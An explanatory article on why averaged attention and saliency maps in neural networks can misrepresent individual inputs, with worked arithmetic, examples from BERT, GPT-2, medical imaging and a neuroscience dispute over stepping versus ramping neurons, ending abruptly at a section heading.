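# Averaged attention maps and individual cases: why the average can mislead, and how to check it

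## Attention maps, saliency maps and the averages made from them

An attention map is a table of numbers taken from a running neural network. For each word of the input, it gives the shares of attention that one small part of the network assigned to the surrounding words. A saliency map scores each part of an input, such as each pixel of an image, by how strongly the output responds to it. Researchers use both to study how a network processes its input. A single map is often noisy, and a large model yields hundreds of them for one sentence, so researchers usually average many maps and describe the model from the average.

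Suppose a hospital runs a model that sorts referral letters by urgency. A researcher records the weights of one attention head (a unit that carries information between positions in the text) on 1,000 letters and averages them. In 500 letters, the head gives 0.80 of its weight to the line with the patient's age and none to the line with the main symptom. In the other 500, it does the reverse. The mean is correctly 0.40 for each line, but no letter has that pattern. A doctor who sees only the averaged map will wrongly think that the head drew on both lines in the letter on her desk. The mean also does not establish that either line changed the urgency score.

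### How an attention head works

A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. Attention heads mix these vectors. The standard formula comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. From each token's current vector the head computes a query, a key and a value, using three learned matrices. To update position *i*, it multiplies the query at *i* with the key at every position *j* and divides by the square root of the key's length, *d*. The result is a score. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, so that the weights are positive and sum to 1. Finally the head multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results:

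$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},\qquad o_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

In this example, a model updates the last of the three tokens in "The dog barked". That token's query is (1, 1, 0, 2), which has four entries, so *d* is 4 and its square root is 2.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
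| The | (0, 0, 3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (1, 0) |
| dog | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (0, 2) |
| barked | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (1, 1) |

The head's output is 0.09 × (1, 0) + 0.67 × (0, 2) + 0.24 × (1, 1), or about (0.33, 1.58). The output depends on both the weights and the value vectors, but the attention map shows only the weights 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. People still commonly read these weights as relevance. For example, *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a monograph, introduces them as reflecting the relevance or importance of each position. Other measures of a token's contribution include the value vector.

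The weighted sum is itself an average, so it blurs what it combines. Vaswani and colleagues gave each layer several heads because, they wrote, a single head would average away the different kinds of information found at different positions. The base-sized BERT and the small GPT-2, two heavily studied language models, each have 12 layers of 12 heads, so a 20-token sentence produces 144 tables of 20 by 20. In GPT-2, nearly half of each table is empty because a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

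### Saliency, ablation and patching

Gradient saliency starts from the output. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the score *S* that an image classifier gives to a class, such as "dog", and computed how fast that score changes as each pixel of a given image *I*₀ changes:

$$w=\left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0},\qquad M_{ij}=|w_{ij}|$$

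For colour images, Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest channel value at each pixel. They motivated the method with a linear classifier, whose weights are the same for every image, so one map works for all inputs and averaging loses nothing. A deep network is not linear, so the derivative depends on the image and approximates the score only near that image. They called their maps image-specific and contrasted them with a synthetic image in the same paper, which was optimised to raise the class score and does not correspond to any particular photograph.

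A gradient predicts the effect of a very small change. In ablation, the researcher actually removes or replaces part of the model or the input and observes what happens to the output. Zero ablation overwrites an internal activation with zeros, and mean ablation overwrites it with its average over a dataset. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer activation patching, a more selective variant that replaces the activation with one saved from a different prompt.

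Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, illustrate activation patching with two prompts. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher saves the activations from the Eiffel Tower run, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one activation replaced by the saved one. If the answer moves to "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the change in that context. The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate where the model stores the language, and could miss the components that recall the city.

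The direction of patching also matters, because putting clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while putting corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. If an output requires both component A and component B, restoring A alone does nothing, but corrupting A alone breaks the output. If either component is enough, restoring A alone brings the output back, and corrupting A alone does nothing.

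Patching results may not hold beyond the prompts tested. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) also prove for idealised connections that patching one component at a time can miss interactions between components. These interactions can be small in practice. When the researchers changed the upstream head in one known pair of heads in GPT-2 small, the downstream head's effect moved by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run.

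### What researchers average over, and what has to line up first

An attention weight has five labels: the instance (the single input the model runs on), the layer, the head, the position that receives information and the position that supplies it. Every averaged map drops at least one of them. The numbers being averaged must then correspond to one another, and often someone has to align them first.

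Sentences differ in length, which complicates any average over instances. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) avoids this problem by scoring heads on 128 synthetic sequences, each made of 100 random tokens repeated once, so that all have length 200. Other papers divide the text into bins. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) plots where certain heads put their attention weight on a single prompt from SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences. To rule out a quirk of that prompt, the paper also averages the share of attention in each bin over the whole test set. The average shows the same pattern as the single prompt, with the weight concentrated on the final tokens.

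Averaging maps across images requires registration, a warp that aligns one image with another. In *Targeted Deep Regression*, Marttala, Langner and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict kidney volume, heart volume and age from body scans in UK Biobank, a British health study, with up to about 31,000 people per task. They warped each saliency map onto a reference scan, one for men and one for women, before averaging. They averaged for the usual reason, that single maps can be noisy and the average brings out general patterns. This works if the differences between maps are noise, but if the network relied on different tissue in different people, averaging hides those differences.

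The average also depends on which cases are included. *Rhamba* (2026), a study of brain-activity scans, averages maps only from correctly classified subjects. *Three-dimensional end-to-end deep learning for brain MRI analysis* (2025) averages the maps for the five most confident predictions in each cohort and overlays the result on one person's brain.

An average over receiving positions collapses each table to one number per supplying token. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, define it for token *j* in a text of *n* tokens as

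$$m_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\omega_j\,\alpha_{ij}$$

where ω is the size of what the head writes from that token. Early tokens have an advantage here, because more later positions can draw on them. Before comparing two models on a document, Maiorca and colleagues therefore subtract the average for each of 50 relative-position bins. Models also cut text into different tokens, so they first spread each token's value over the characters it covers.

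Averaging over the heads of one model mixes heads that do different jobs, even though their tables all have the same shape. This is the blurring that several heads were meant to prevent. Heads can't be matched between models, since head 5 of one has no counterpart in another, so Maiorca and colleagues use ten bins of relative depth instead. Averages over layers also assume that the seventh position still stands for the seventh token deep inside the network. *LLMs Explain't* (2026), which treats averaging across heads, layers or both as standard procedure, argues that this assumption is not defensible in the inner layers, where attention has already mixed information from other positions into each vector.

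The last common average ignores position and groups attention by token type. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) average the attention from one vocabulary entry to another, such as from "was" to "October", over a whole corpus. They also build a version for a single context and treat a head's departure from that version's prediction as the computation specific to that context. When they replaced every head with its corpus average early in the training of three Pythia models, the loss on real text did not change. But the models diverged from the average around the time they began to continue patterns from earlier in the prompt.

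### The corpus studies of 2019

Much of this practice goes back to two papers from June 2019. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) averaged the attention of BERT's 144 heads over 1,000 Wikipedia segments of at most 128 tokens. To convert attention between tokens into attention between words, they summed the attention going to the pieces of a split word and averaged the attention coming from them, so that the attention from each word still summed to 1.

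In BERT, more than half the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separator, a token that marks where a passage ends. An even spread would have given it about 1/64. Yet from layer 5 on, the gradients for this attention were very small, so adjusting it would hardly affect BERT's output. Clark and colleagues suggested that heads attend to the separator when their function does not apply. For example, one head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, and for most words other than nouns it put its weight on the separator. An average over all words would hide what that head does for the few that are direct objects.

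Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, did the same kind of work on GPT-2 with 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They found 57% of attention on the first token, judged it uninformative and excluded it. They then computed what share of each head's remaining attention fell on each part of speech. Nouns received 43% in one head, against a mean of 21% over all heads. They also measured how far individual sentences depart from a head's mean map:

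$$\text{Variability}=\frac{\sum_x\sum_{i,j}|\alpha_{ij}(x)-\bar\alpha_{ij}|}{2\sum_x\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}(x)}$$

The measure is 0 when every sentence *x* has the mean map, and it cannot exceed 1. Vig and Belinkov used only the first ten tokens of each sentence, so that every position had enough data. (For the invented referral letters the formula gives 0.40, if the leftover weight always falls on the same line.)

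They found that, of all the heads, head 11 of layer 4 had the attention that best matched grammatical relations between words, with 42% of it joining related words. It also had the lowest variability, 0.004, because it puts its weight on the previous token, so the mean map fits each sentence almost perfectly. But it is wrong to conclude from the grammar score that this head tracks syntax, because neighbouring tokens in the corpus have a 42% chance of being grammatically related anyway.

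### Claims about populations and claims about instances

Both 2019 papers make population claims, which are statements about a mean or a distribution over a set of inputs. Neither set out to explain single predictions. Clark and colleagues said they wanted to know what information a model learns, and they considered a head that learns a grammatical relation an important finding even if the model does not always use it. Vig and Belinkov noted recent doubts about attention as an explanation of individual predictions. "On this letter, the head drew on the symptom" is an instance claim, and it needs evidence about that letter, or at least evidence that the letters hardly differ.

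The average and the individual case sometimes hardly differ. Maiorca and colleagues computed each head's share of a model's total attention and found that the shares on one document correlated at 0.95 with the average over the model's other documents. This supports a claim about how much weighted attention each head contributes in an individual case, but not about where that attention goes.

An instance claim also has to be faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses "plausibility" for how convincing people find an explanation and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the process behind the prediction. The paper describes a judge who sees a forecast of reoffending with an explanation and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation. The paper treats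 a heat-map as a claim about which parts of the input matter, which researchers can test by erasing those parts. It also calls for faithfulness to be graded by degree, down to single inputs if necessary.

Averaging tends to make a map more plausible. A smooth map averaged from thousands of scans, with the kidneys highlighted, is more convincing than a single speckled one. Marttala and colleagues report that their averaged maps highlight medically relevant regions, but this agreement with anatomy mostly shows that the maps are plausible. Testing whether a map is faithful for one patient would require changing the highlighted region in that patient's scan and checking whether the prediction changes.

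An averaged map therefore supports a claim about a single input only if the average resembles the cases that went into it and the averaged quantity measures influence on the output. Either condition can hold without the other. GPT-2's previous-token head has nearly the same map on every sentence, so the average resembles the individual cases, but this doesn't show whether the head's output matters to any prediction. If the hospital's researcher had measured true influence on the urgency score and found the same split between the two groups of letters, the mean would still have described neither group.

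## How an average can differ from every case in it

The averaged map of the referral letters misleads because two groups of letters follow opposite patterns. This is one of several ways a correct mean can fail to describe any of the cases behind it. Each can be shown with a line or two of arithmetic, and none depends on noise or a small sample, so collecting more letters does not help.

### Mixtures

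Suppose an attention head splits its weight between two tokens. On half the prompts the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and on the other half they are 0.1 and 0.9. The mean weight is 0.5 for each token. A head that gave each token 0.5 on every prompt would have the same mean, and so would a head that gave all its weight to one token on half the prompts and to the other token on the rest.

The averaged map also looks more spread out than the maps that went into it. The usual measure of spread over tokens is entropy:

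$$H(p)=-\sum_j p_j\log_2 p_j$$

Entropy is 0 bits when one token gets all the weight and 1 bit when two tokens share it equally. Here every single map has an entropy of 0.47 bits, but the averaged map has 1 bit. The error always goes in this direction, because entropy is concave: a straight line between two points on its graph never rises above the graph. Jensen's inequality states that a concave function of an average is at least as large as the average of the function:

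$$H(\mathbb{E}[p])\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[H(p)]$$

The entropy of an averaged attention map is higher than the average entropy of the individual maps, unless all the maps are identical. So a diffuse averaged map doesn't show that the head spreads its attention on any given prompt.

A researcher can infer much more about individual prompts from a sharp averaged map than from a diffuse one. If one token gets 0.95 of the attention on average, the other tokens together get an average of 0.05. At most 10% of the prompts can then give those other tokens a combined 0.5 or more, since 10% of the prompts at 0.5 would already account for the whole 0.05.

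Jensen's inequality matters for later steps in the network too. Many networks contain units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative numbers into 0. If such a unit receives +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, its average output is 0.5. But the average input is 0, and the unit's output for an input of 0 is 0. The difference between 0.5 and 0 is the Jensen gap. Adler and colleagues found that this gap was small for the step that turns a token's current vector into a value vector, but it has to be measured again for any other step.

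### Tokens that are rarely present

An average over a corpus usually counts a token's attention as 0 wherever the token does not occur. The mean is then a product of two quantities:

$$\mathbb{E}[A]=\Pr(\text{present})\times\mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{present}]$$

A token that occurs in 10% of contexts and gets 0.8 of the weight there has a mean of 0.08 across all contexts. A token that is always present and always gets 0.1 has a mean of 0.10, so it ranks higher, even though the rare token gets eight times as much weight wherever it occurs. Pooled attention scores for a gene are diluted in the same way when few cells express it.

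Adler and colleagues distinguish the two quantities by also averaging over only the contexts where the token occurs. To estimate the weights in a particular context, they rescale the presence-only averages of its tokens to sum to 1. For a context containing only the two tokens above, the estimate would be 0.89 for the rare token and 0.11 for the common one. This method assumes that the presence-only averages keep the same proportions in every context, which may not be true.

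### Weights that vary with the value

A head's contribution is the weight times the value vector, and the mean of a product is not the product of the means. The difference is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together:

$$\mathbb{E}[Av]=\mathbb{E}[A]\,\mathbb{E}[v]+\mathrm{Cov}(A,v)$$

For simplicity, let the value be a single number:

| Prompts | Weight *A* | Value *v* | Contribution *Av* |
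|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.9 | +1 | +0.9 |
| Second half | 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0 | +0.4 |

Multiplying the mean weight by the mean value gives zero, which wrongly suggests that the head contributes nothing. The true mean contribution is 0.4, all of it from the covariance. If the larger weight went with the negative value instead, the mean contribution would be −0.4 with the same mean weight and mean value, so the two means are not enough to determine even its sign. The correct mean of 0.4 also differs from the contribution in each half of the prompts.

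Adler and colleagues write a head's average contribution in this form, token by token, and then approximate it by dropping the covariance, though they do not claim that the covariance is zero in general. As the Pythia models diverged from their averages, attention became correlated with the values it carried.

### Contributions of opposite sign

Even when a researcher averages the contributions themselves, those that push the output up can cancel those that push it down. Taking absolute values first prevents the cancelling but discards the direction. Consider three heads, each measured on two equally common kinds of prompt:

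| Head | First kind | Second kind | Signed mean | Absolute mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Constant | +0.6 | +0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The signed mean alone does not distinguish the switching head from the idle one, and the absolute mean alone does not distinguish it from the constant one, but a researcher who reports both can tell all three apart. The two means are equal in size only if the contribution never changes sign. Because gradient saliency maps use absolute values, their average can show that a region matters, but not whether it raised the class score in some images and lowered it in others.

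### Correlations between groups

Researchers often average within groups first and then compare the groups. Suppose that three clinics send referral letters to the hospital, and that for each letter the researcher records the head's weight on the symptom line and the model's urgency score:

| Clinic | Weights | Urgency scores | Mean weight | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 4, 3, 2 | 0.2 | 3 |
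| B | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 6, 5, 4 | 0.4 | 5 |
| C | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 8, 7, 6 | 0.6 | 7 |

The correlation across the three pairs of means is +1. Within every clinic it is −1, so letters with more weight on the symptom line have lower scores. Across all nine letters, ignoring the clinics, it is +0.6.

The classic warning about this is *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, by the sociologist W. S. Robinson (1950). Robinson examined studies of voting, crime and birth rates that correlated the percentages of whole areas because data on individuals were not available. He called such correlations ecological. He wrote that the researchers wanted to learn about people but substituted areas for people without saying so. The error of inferring an individual relationship from a group one later became known as the ecological fallacy.

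Robinson's examples came from the 1930 United States census, for people aged 10 and over:

| Correlation with illiteracy | Individuals | States | Nine census divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being born abroad | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

For foreign birth the sign flips. About 10% of immigrants were illiterate, against 3% of people born in the country, but immigrants tended to settle in states where the native population was more literate. (In 2011 te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian found that Robinson had used the wrong state-level data, and corrected −0.53 to −0.46. The reversal remains.)

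The percentages for an area do not determine how two traits are related among the people who live there. New England had 6.7 million residents, of whom 76,000 were Black and 244,000 were illiterate. From these totals alone, the number who were both could be anything from 0 to 76,000, and the correlation between the two traits within New England could be anything from −0.02 to 0.55. The census recorded 4,000 people who were both, which gives a correlation of 0.01.

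Robinson also gave the exact relation between the correlations. Let *r* be the correlation over all individuals, *r_w* the average correlation within groups, and η² the share of a variable's variance that lies between groups. The correlation between groups is then

$$r_e=\frac{r-\sqrt{1-\eta_X^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_Y^2}\;r_w}{\eta_X\,\eta_Y}$$

For the clinics, η² is 0.8 for both variables, so the formula gives (0.6 − 0.2 × −1) / 0.8 = 1, as it should. Robinson used the formula to explain why his correlations were larger for nine divisions than for 48 states. When areas are merged, a smaller share of the variance lies between groups. This shrinks the denominator, which usually outweighs the other changes. For the same reason, a study of attention that averages over a few broad task families may show a stronger correlation than one that averages over many narrow ones.

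Robinson wrote that ecological (group-level) correlations "cannot" stand in for individual ones. That is correct, but group correlations are still useful for questions about groups, such as which clinics send letters with high scores.

Simpson's paradox is the related case in which a comparison holds in every group and reverses in the total. Suppose the researcher now compares the mean weight on the symptom line in urgent and routine letters, from two clinics:

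| | Urgent letters | Routine letters |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic D | 0.3 (90 letters) | 0.2 (10 letters) |
| Clinic E | 0.8 (10 letters) | 0.7 (90 letters) |
| Both | 0.35 | 0.65 |

In each clinic, the head on average puts more weight on the symptom line when the letter is urgent. When the two clinics' letters are pooled, the average weight is much lower for urgent letters than for other letters, because most urgent letters come from the clinic whose letters get low weights whether or not they are urgent. Both comparisons are arithmetically correct. If a letter's clinic is known, that clinic's averages are the better guide, but they are still averages, and splitting the letters further might reverse the result again.

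### Learning curves

Psychologists met the same problem with learning curves, which plot the share of correct answers against the amount of practice. The average curve for many learners usually rises smoothly. William Estes (1956) argued in *The Problem of Inference from Curves Based on Group Data* that any such curve could have come from infinitely many different populations of individual curves.

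For example, suppose each learner gets everything wrong until the answer suddenly becomes clear, with a 20% chance of this happening on each trial. The share of learners who know the answer after *n* trials is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, or 20%, 36%, 49%, 59% and so on. This curve is smooth, although each learner improves in a single jump. The mean would be the same if everyone improved gradually along the curve.

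Averaging can also change the shape of a curve even when every individual curve has the same form. If one learner's error rate halves on each trial and another's falls by a tenth, both improve at a constant rate. Their mean error falls by about 30% on the first trial but only about 10% on the eleventh, when the slow learner makes nearly all the remaining errors. Learning therefore appears to slow down with practice in the mean curve, although neither learner's rate of improvement changes. The average of several straight lines, by contrast, is a straight line with their average slope.

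Estes wanted psychologists to keep using mean curves. If a hypothesis about individuals is precise, researchers can work out the mean curve it implies and compare that with the data. A mismatch refutes the hypothesis, but a match does not rule out other hypotheses that imply the same mean curve.

### Neurons that step or ramp

Neuroscientists have spent a decade on a dispute of this kind. In the standard experiment, a monkey watches moving dots and reports their overall direction by looking at one of two targets. Averaged over many trials, the firing rate of neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), part of the parietal cortex, gradually rises before a look towards one target and gradually falls before a look towards the other. Many researchers interpret these ramps as the brain adding up noisy evidence until the total reaches a threshold.

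Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, pointed out that sudden jumps at varying times would produce the same ramp. If a neuron jumps from a rate *r*₀ to a rate *r*₁ at a random time *T*, its mean rate at time *t* is

$$\mathbb{E}[r(t)]=r_0+(r_1-r_0)\,\Pr(T\le t)$$

A neuron's firing rate might jump from 20 to 40 spikes per second on every trial, at a time equally likely to fall anywhere between 200 and 600 milliseconds. The mean across trials then rises in a straight line over that interval and passes 30 at 400 milliseconds, although the neuron never fires at that rate on any trial.

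A single trial shows when the neuron fired but not the underlying rate, so researchers must infer the rate with a model. Latimer and colleagues fitted two models to each of 40 neurons whose averages ramped. In the ramping model, the rate drifts with random wobbles until it hits an upper bound. In the stepping model, the rate jumps once, up or down. They compared the models with a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity. The stepping model scored better for 31 neurons. Strong evidence favoured stepping in 25 neurons and ramping in 6.

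Both models reproduced the average response fairly well. The stepping model explained 94% of its variance and the ramping model explained 78%. They differed more clearly in how well they predicted the variance across trials. The stepping model explained 40% of the pattern in that variance, while the ramping model predicted it worse than a constant would have.

Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on “Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex”*, objected that steps did not fit other experiments. If a step marked the end of the decision, neurons should have stayed at a neutral rate until just before the answer on slow trials when monkeys could answer whenever they were ready, but they did not. In another task, a sequence of shapes supplied the evidence. If each neuron stepped only once, later shapes should have had less effect because more neurons would already have stepped,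 but the effect did not shrink. These arguments still rely largely on averages, but on averages that should look different if neurons step, which is the use that Estes recommended.

They also argued that the comparison was unfair because the stepping model could place its jump anywhere in the trial, while the ramping model had to start at a fixed time. They estimated that the monkey needed between 70 and 310 milliseconds to decide, in trials of 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, so a short ramp that began late could be mistaken for a step. Latimer's team replied in *Response to Comment on “Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex”* (2016) that such points were "not germane" to their finding that stepping described most of the neurons better than the standard ramping model. That is fair as a statement about the two models, but the title of their original paper made a claim about what neurons do.

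The sharpest criticism came from Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016), who pointed out in *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping* that the ramping model had an upper bound but no lower one. A falling rate in the model kept falling until it was close to zero, whereas real LIP neurons level off at about 10 spikes per second. Every late spike on such a trial therefore counted against ramping. To test this, they simulated neurons that ramped, and the comparison identified them correctly with one exception. When they added a constant 10 spikes per second to the same simulated rates, the comparison strongly favoured stepping.

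The real neurons fitted this diagnosis. Of the 9 neurons whose low rate was under 2 spikes per second, 5 had been classified as ramping, compared with only 4 of the other 31. In a second set of 16 neurons, Zylberberg and Shadlen removed spikes at random to lower the overall rate, and the number classified as ramping doubled. They did not build a corrected ramping model, so they showed a bias but not how the comparison would have come out without it.

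Zoltowski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons*, provided such a model, with a baseline above zero and a more flexible link between the hidden signal and the firing rate. It accounted for about as many neurons as the stepping model did. For many neurons, though, the fitted ramps fluctuated so much that they were harder to distinguish from steps.

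One difficulty is that a single neuron yields little data. *Movement controls bias decision-signal estimates across the brain* reports how often a step-or-ramp comparison picks the right model for simulated neurons. With clean spikes, a rate of 20 per second and about 40 trials, roughly what one neuron provides in a large set of brain recordings, the comparison was right 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reaching 80% took about 160 trials, or 320 with realistically irregular spikes. True ramps became harder to recognise as their random wobble grew, while true steps remained easy to recognise. This is a reason to be cautious about any neuron that a comparison labels as stepping.

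The same ambiguity appeared outside LIP. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* made the same kind of comparison in mice that timed their own movements, and assigned about half the single trials to each model. The researchers still favoured slow ramps because of three other lines of evidence.

Recording many neurons at once reduces the dependence on a model. This is hard in LIP because neurons that respond to the same place in the visual field are not clustered together, as *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* explains. In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024) used new probes to record up to 203 LIP neurons simultaneously in two monkeys, and combined the neurons' activity into one signal for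 each trial. Unlike the averages, the single-trial signals meandered and drifted apart over time. Their variance and their correlations from one moment to the next closely followed the pattern expected from gradual accumulation of noisy evidence. Three different ways of weighting the neurons gave similar traces, so the result does not depend on having looked for a ramp.

But a weighted sum of neurons is also a kind of average. Latimer and colleagues had already noted that a population could ramp on a single trial while its neurons stepped at different times. The recordings are therefore good evidence that the decision signal in LIP develops gradually on each trial, but weaker evidence about how any one neuron behaves. They also let researchers compare brain areas. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* reports that LIP and the superior colliculus, a midbrain area that receives signals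 from LIP, have similar trial averages during this task but different dynamics on single trials.

### When the mean does describe individuals

Neuroscientists have to infer a hidden firing rate, but researchers who study transformers can read every attention weight on every prompt exactly. They still need modelling assumptions to sort prompts into types or name the strategy behind a map, but they can measure the spread of the weights directly. The mean describes individual prompts well when the spread is small, the weights form a single cluster and no relevant covariance is left out.

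A small spread is the most useful of these, because it limits the damage from everything else. Chebyshev's inequality holds for a distribution of any shape with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

$$\Pr(|A-\mu|\ge k\sigma)\le \frac{1}{k^2}$$

If a head's weight on some token has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.02 across prompts, then the weight is between 0.50 and 0.70 on at least 96% of them. Whether that range is narrow enough depends on the claim. It supports "this token gets at least half the weight on nearly every prompt", but not a claim about the second decimal place.

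With a larger spread, the shape of the distribution matters. A mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 can come from weights clustered around 0.5, or from two groups at 0.3 and 0.7 with nothing between them. A histogram shows the difference. Even a single cluster can have a long tail that pulls the mean weight away from its value for a typical prompt, so checking the median also helps.

Covariance matters when the claim goes beyond the weight itself. Its size can never exceed the product of the two standard deviations:

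$$|\mathrm{Cov}(A,v)|\le\sigma_A\,\sigma_v$$

When an attention weight hardly varies, its covariance with the value is small unless the values vary a great deal. If the standard deviation is 0.02 for the weight and 1 for the value, multiplying their means gives the mean contribution to within 0.02. The contribution on each prompt can still be far from that mean. For example, if the weight is always 0.5 and the value is +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, the covariance and the mean contribution are both zero, yet the head contributes +0.5 or −0.5 on every prompt. The mean is close to the contribution on individual prompts only if the contributions themselves vary little.

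## Which quantity an attention weight stands for

A head's contribution depends on the values as well as the weights, so "how much the model attends to this token" can mean several things. Researchers have measured at least six of these quantities, and they can rank the same tokens in opposite orders on a single input, even without averaging.

### One head, measured several ways

Suppose a head attends to three tokens with weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. For simplicity, let each token's value be a single number: 0.1, 2 and −3. The head's output is then 0.07 + 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.17.

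| Quantity | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before the softmax | 1.95 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Weight | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Contribution (weight × value) | 0.07 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Size of the contribution | 0.07 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Share of the output | 0.41 | 2.35 | −1.76 |
| Effect on the output of a small rise in the score, per unit | −0.05 | 0.37 | −0.32 |
| Change in the output if the token is deleted | +0.16 | −0.46 | +0.35 |

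The first token has by far the largest weight and the smallest contribution.

The softmax converts scores into weights. Adding 5 to all three scores leaves the weights unchanged, so only the differences between scores affect the weights, and averaging raw scores over many prompts mixes in arbitrary offsets. The same score can also produce different weights, depending on the other tokens. If the sentence had three more tokens with a score of 1.95, the first token's weight would fall from 0.7 to 0.23.

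Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length, or norm, of the weighted value vector:

$$\lVert\alpha_{ij}\,\tilde v_j\rVert=\alpha_{ij}\,\lVert\tilde v_j\rVert$$

Here ṽ is the value vector after the head's output matrix has converted it to the form the head adds to the token's own vector. A norm is never negative, so this measure ranks the third token second but doesn't show that the token lowers the output.

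A newer measure includes the direction. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, project each weighted value vector onto the output and divide by the output's squared length:

$$c_{ij}=\frac{\langle o_i,\ \alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j\rangle}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2}=\alpha_{ij}\times\frac{\lVert\tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\times\cos(o_i,\tilde v_j)$$

The three factors are the weight, the relative magnitude and the alignment, which is a cosine. It is 1 if the value vector points the same way as the output, 0 if the two are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. These contribution weights sum to 1, but one of them can be negative or greater than 1, as the "share of the output" row shows. They become very large when the contributions nearly cancel and leave a small output. The output *o* can be that of one head or of all the heads in a layer together, and using all the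 heads lets a researcher compare them.

The last two rows of the table describe interventions. Slightly raising the first token's score lowers the output, even though the token's value is positive, because that value (0.1) is below the current output (0.17) and the extra weight comes from the other tokens. The sign of the first token's effect depends on how the researcher removes it. Deleting the token and rescaling the other two weights raises the output to 0.33, while setting its value to zero and leaving the weights unchanged lowers the output to 0.10.

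Gradient-weighted attention brings in the model's final answer. In its simplest form it multiplies each weight by the rate at which a class score *S* changes with that weight, and drops negative results:

$$g_{ij}=\max\!\left(0,\ \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial\alpha_{ij}}\right)$$

If *S* is the head's output, this gives 0.07, 0.4 and 0. For a rival class whose score is minus the output, it gives 0, 0 and 0.3. The same head on the same input therefore has a different map for each class. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) describes a fuller version, which replaces the weight with a relevance score traced back from the output and combines the results across layers. This version also removes negative contributions, so evidence against a class does not appear on that class's map.

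### How value vectors change BERT's averages

Kobayashi and colleagues repeated the BERT study by Clark's team on 992 of the same Wikipedia sequences, measuring norms as well as weights. The average weights were again highest on the separator, the first token, commas and full stops. But when measured by norms, these tokens all generally contributed little.

Heads that put more weight on a separator tended to read a shorter value vector from it, so the two factors cancel. The rank correlation between the weight and the length of the value vector was −0.69 for separators but only −0.06 for ordinary words. This supports the earlier suggestion that a head attends to the separator when its function doesn't apply to the input.

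BERT also reduces the contribution of common words through their value vectors. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while attention weights had almost no relation to word frequency (0.06). An averaged map of the weights therefore doesn't show this effect.

Kobayashi and colleagues then trained German-to-English translation models and tested how well each measure recovered word pairs matched by hand. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% for weights and 25.0% for norms, compared with 28.4% for a standard alignment program. Norms therefore recovered translation pairs better, though a model might also use words outside those pairs.

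For the single head with the largest average norm, the mean error over five training runs was 35.5%, which is not close to the error of any individual run. Four of the runs had errors between 23.6% and 25.7%, and the fifth had an error of 77.5%.

### Attention sinks

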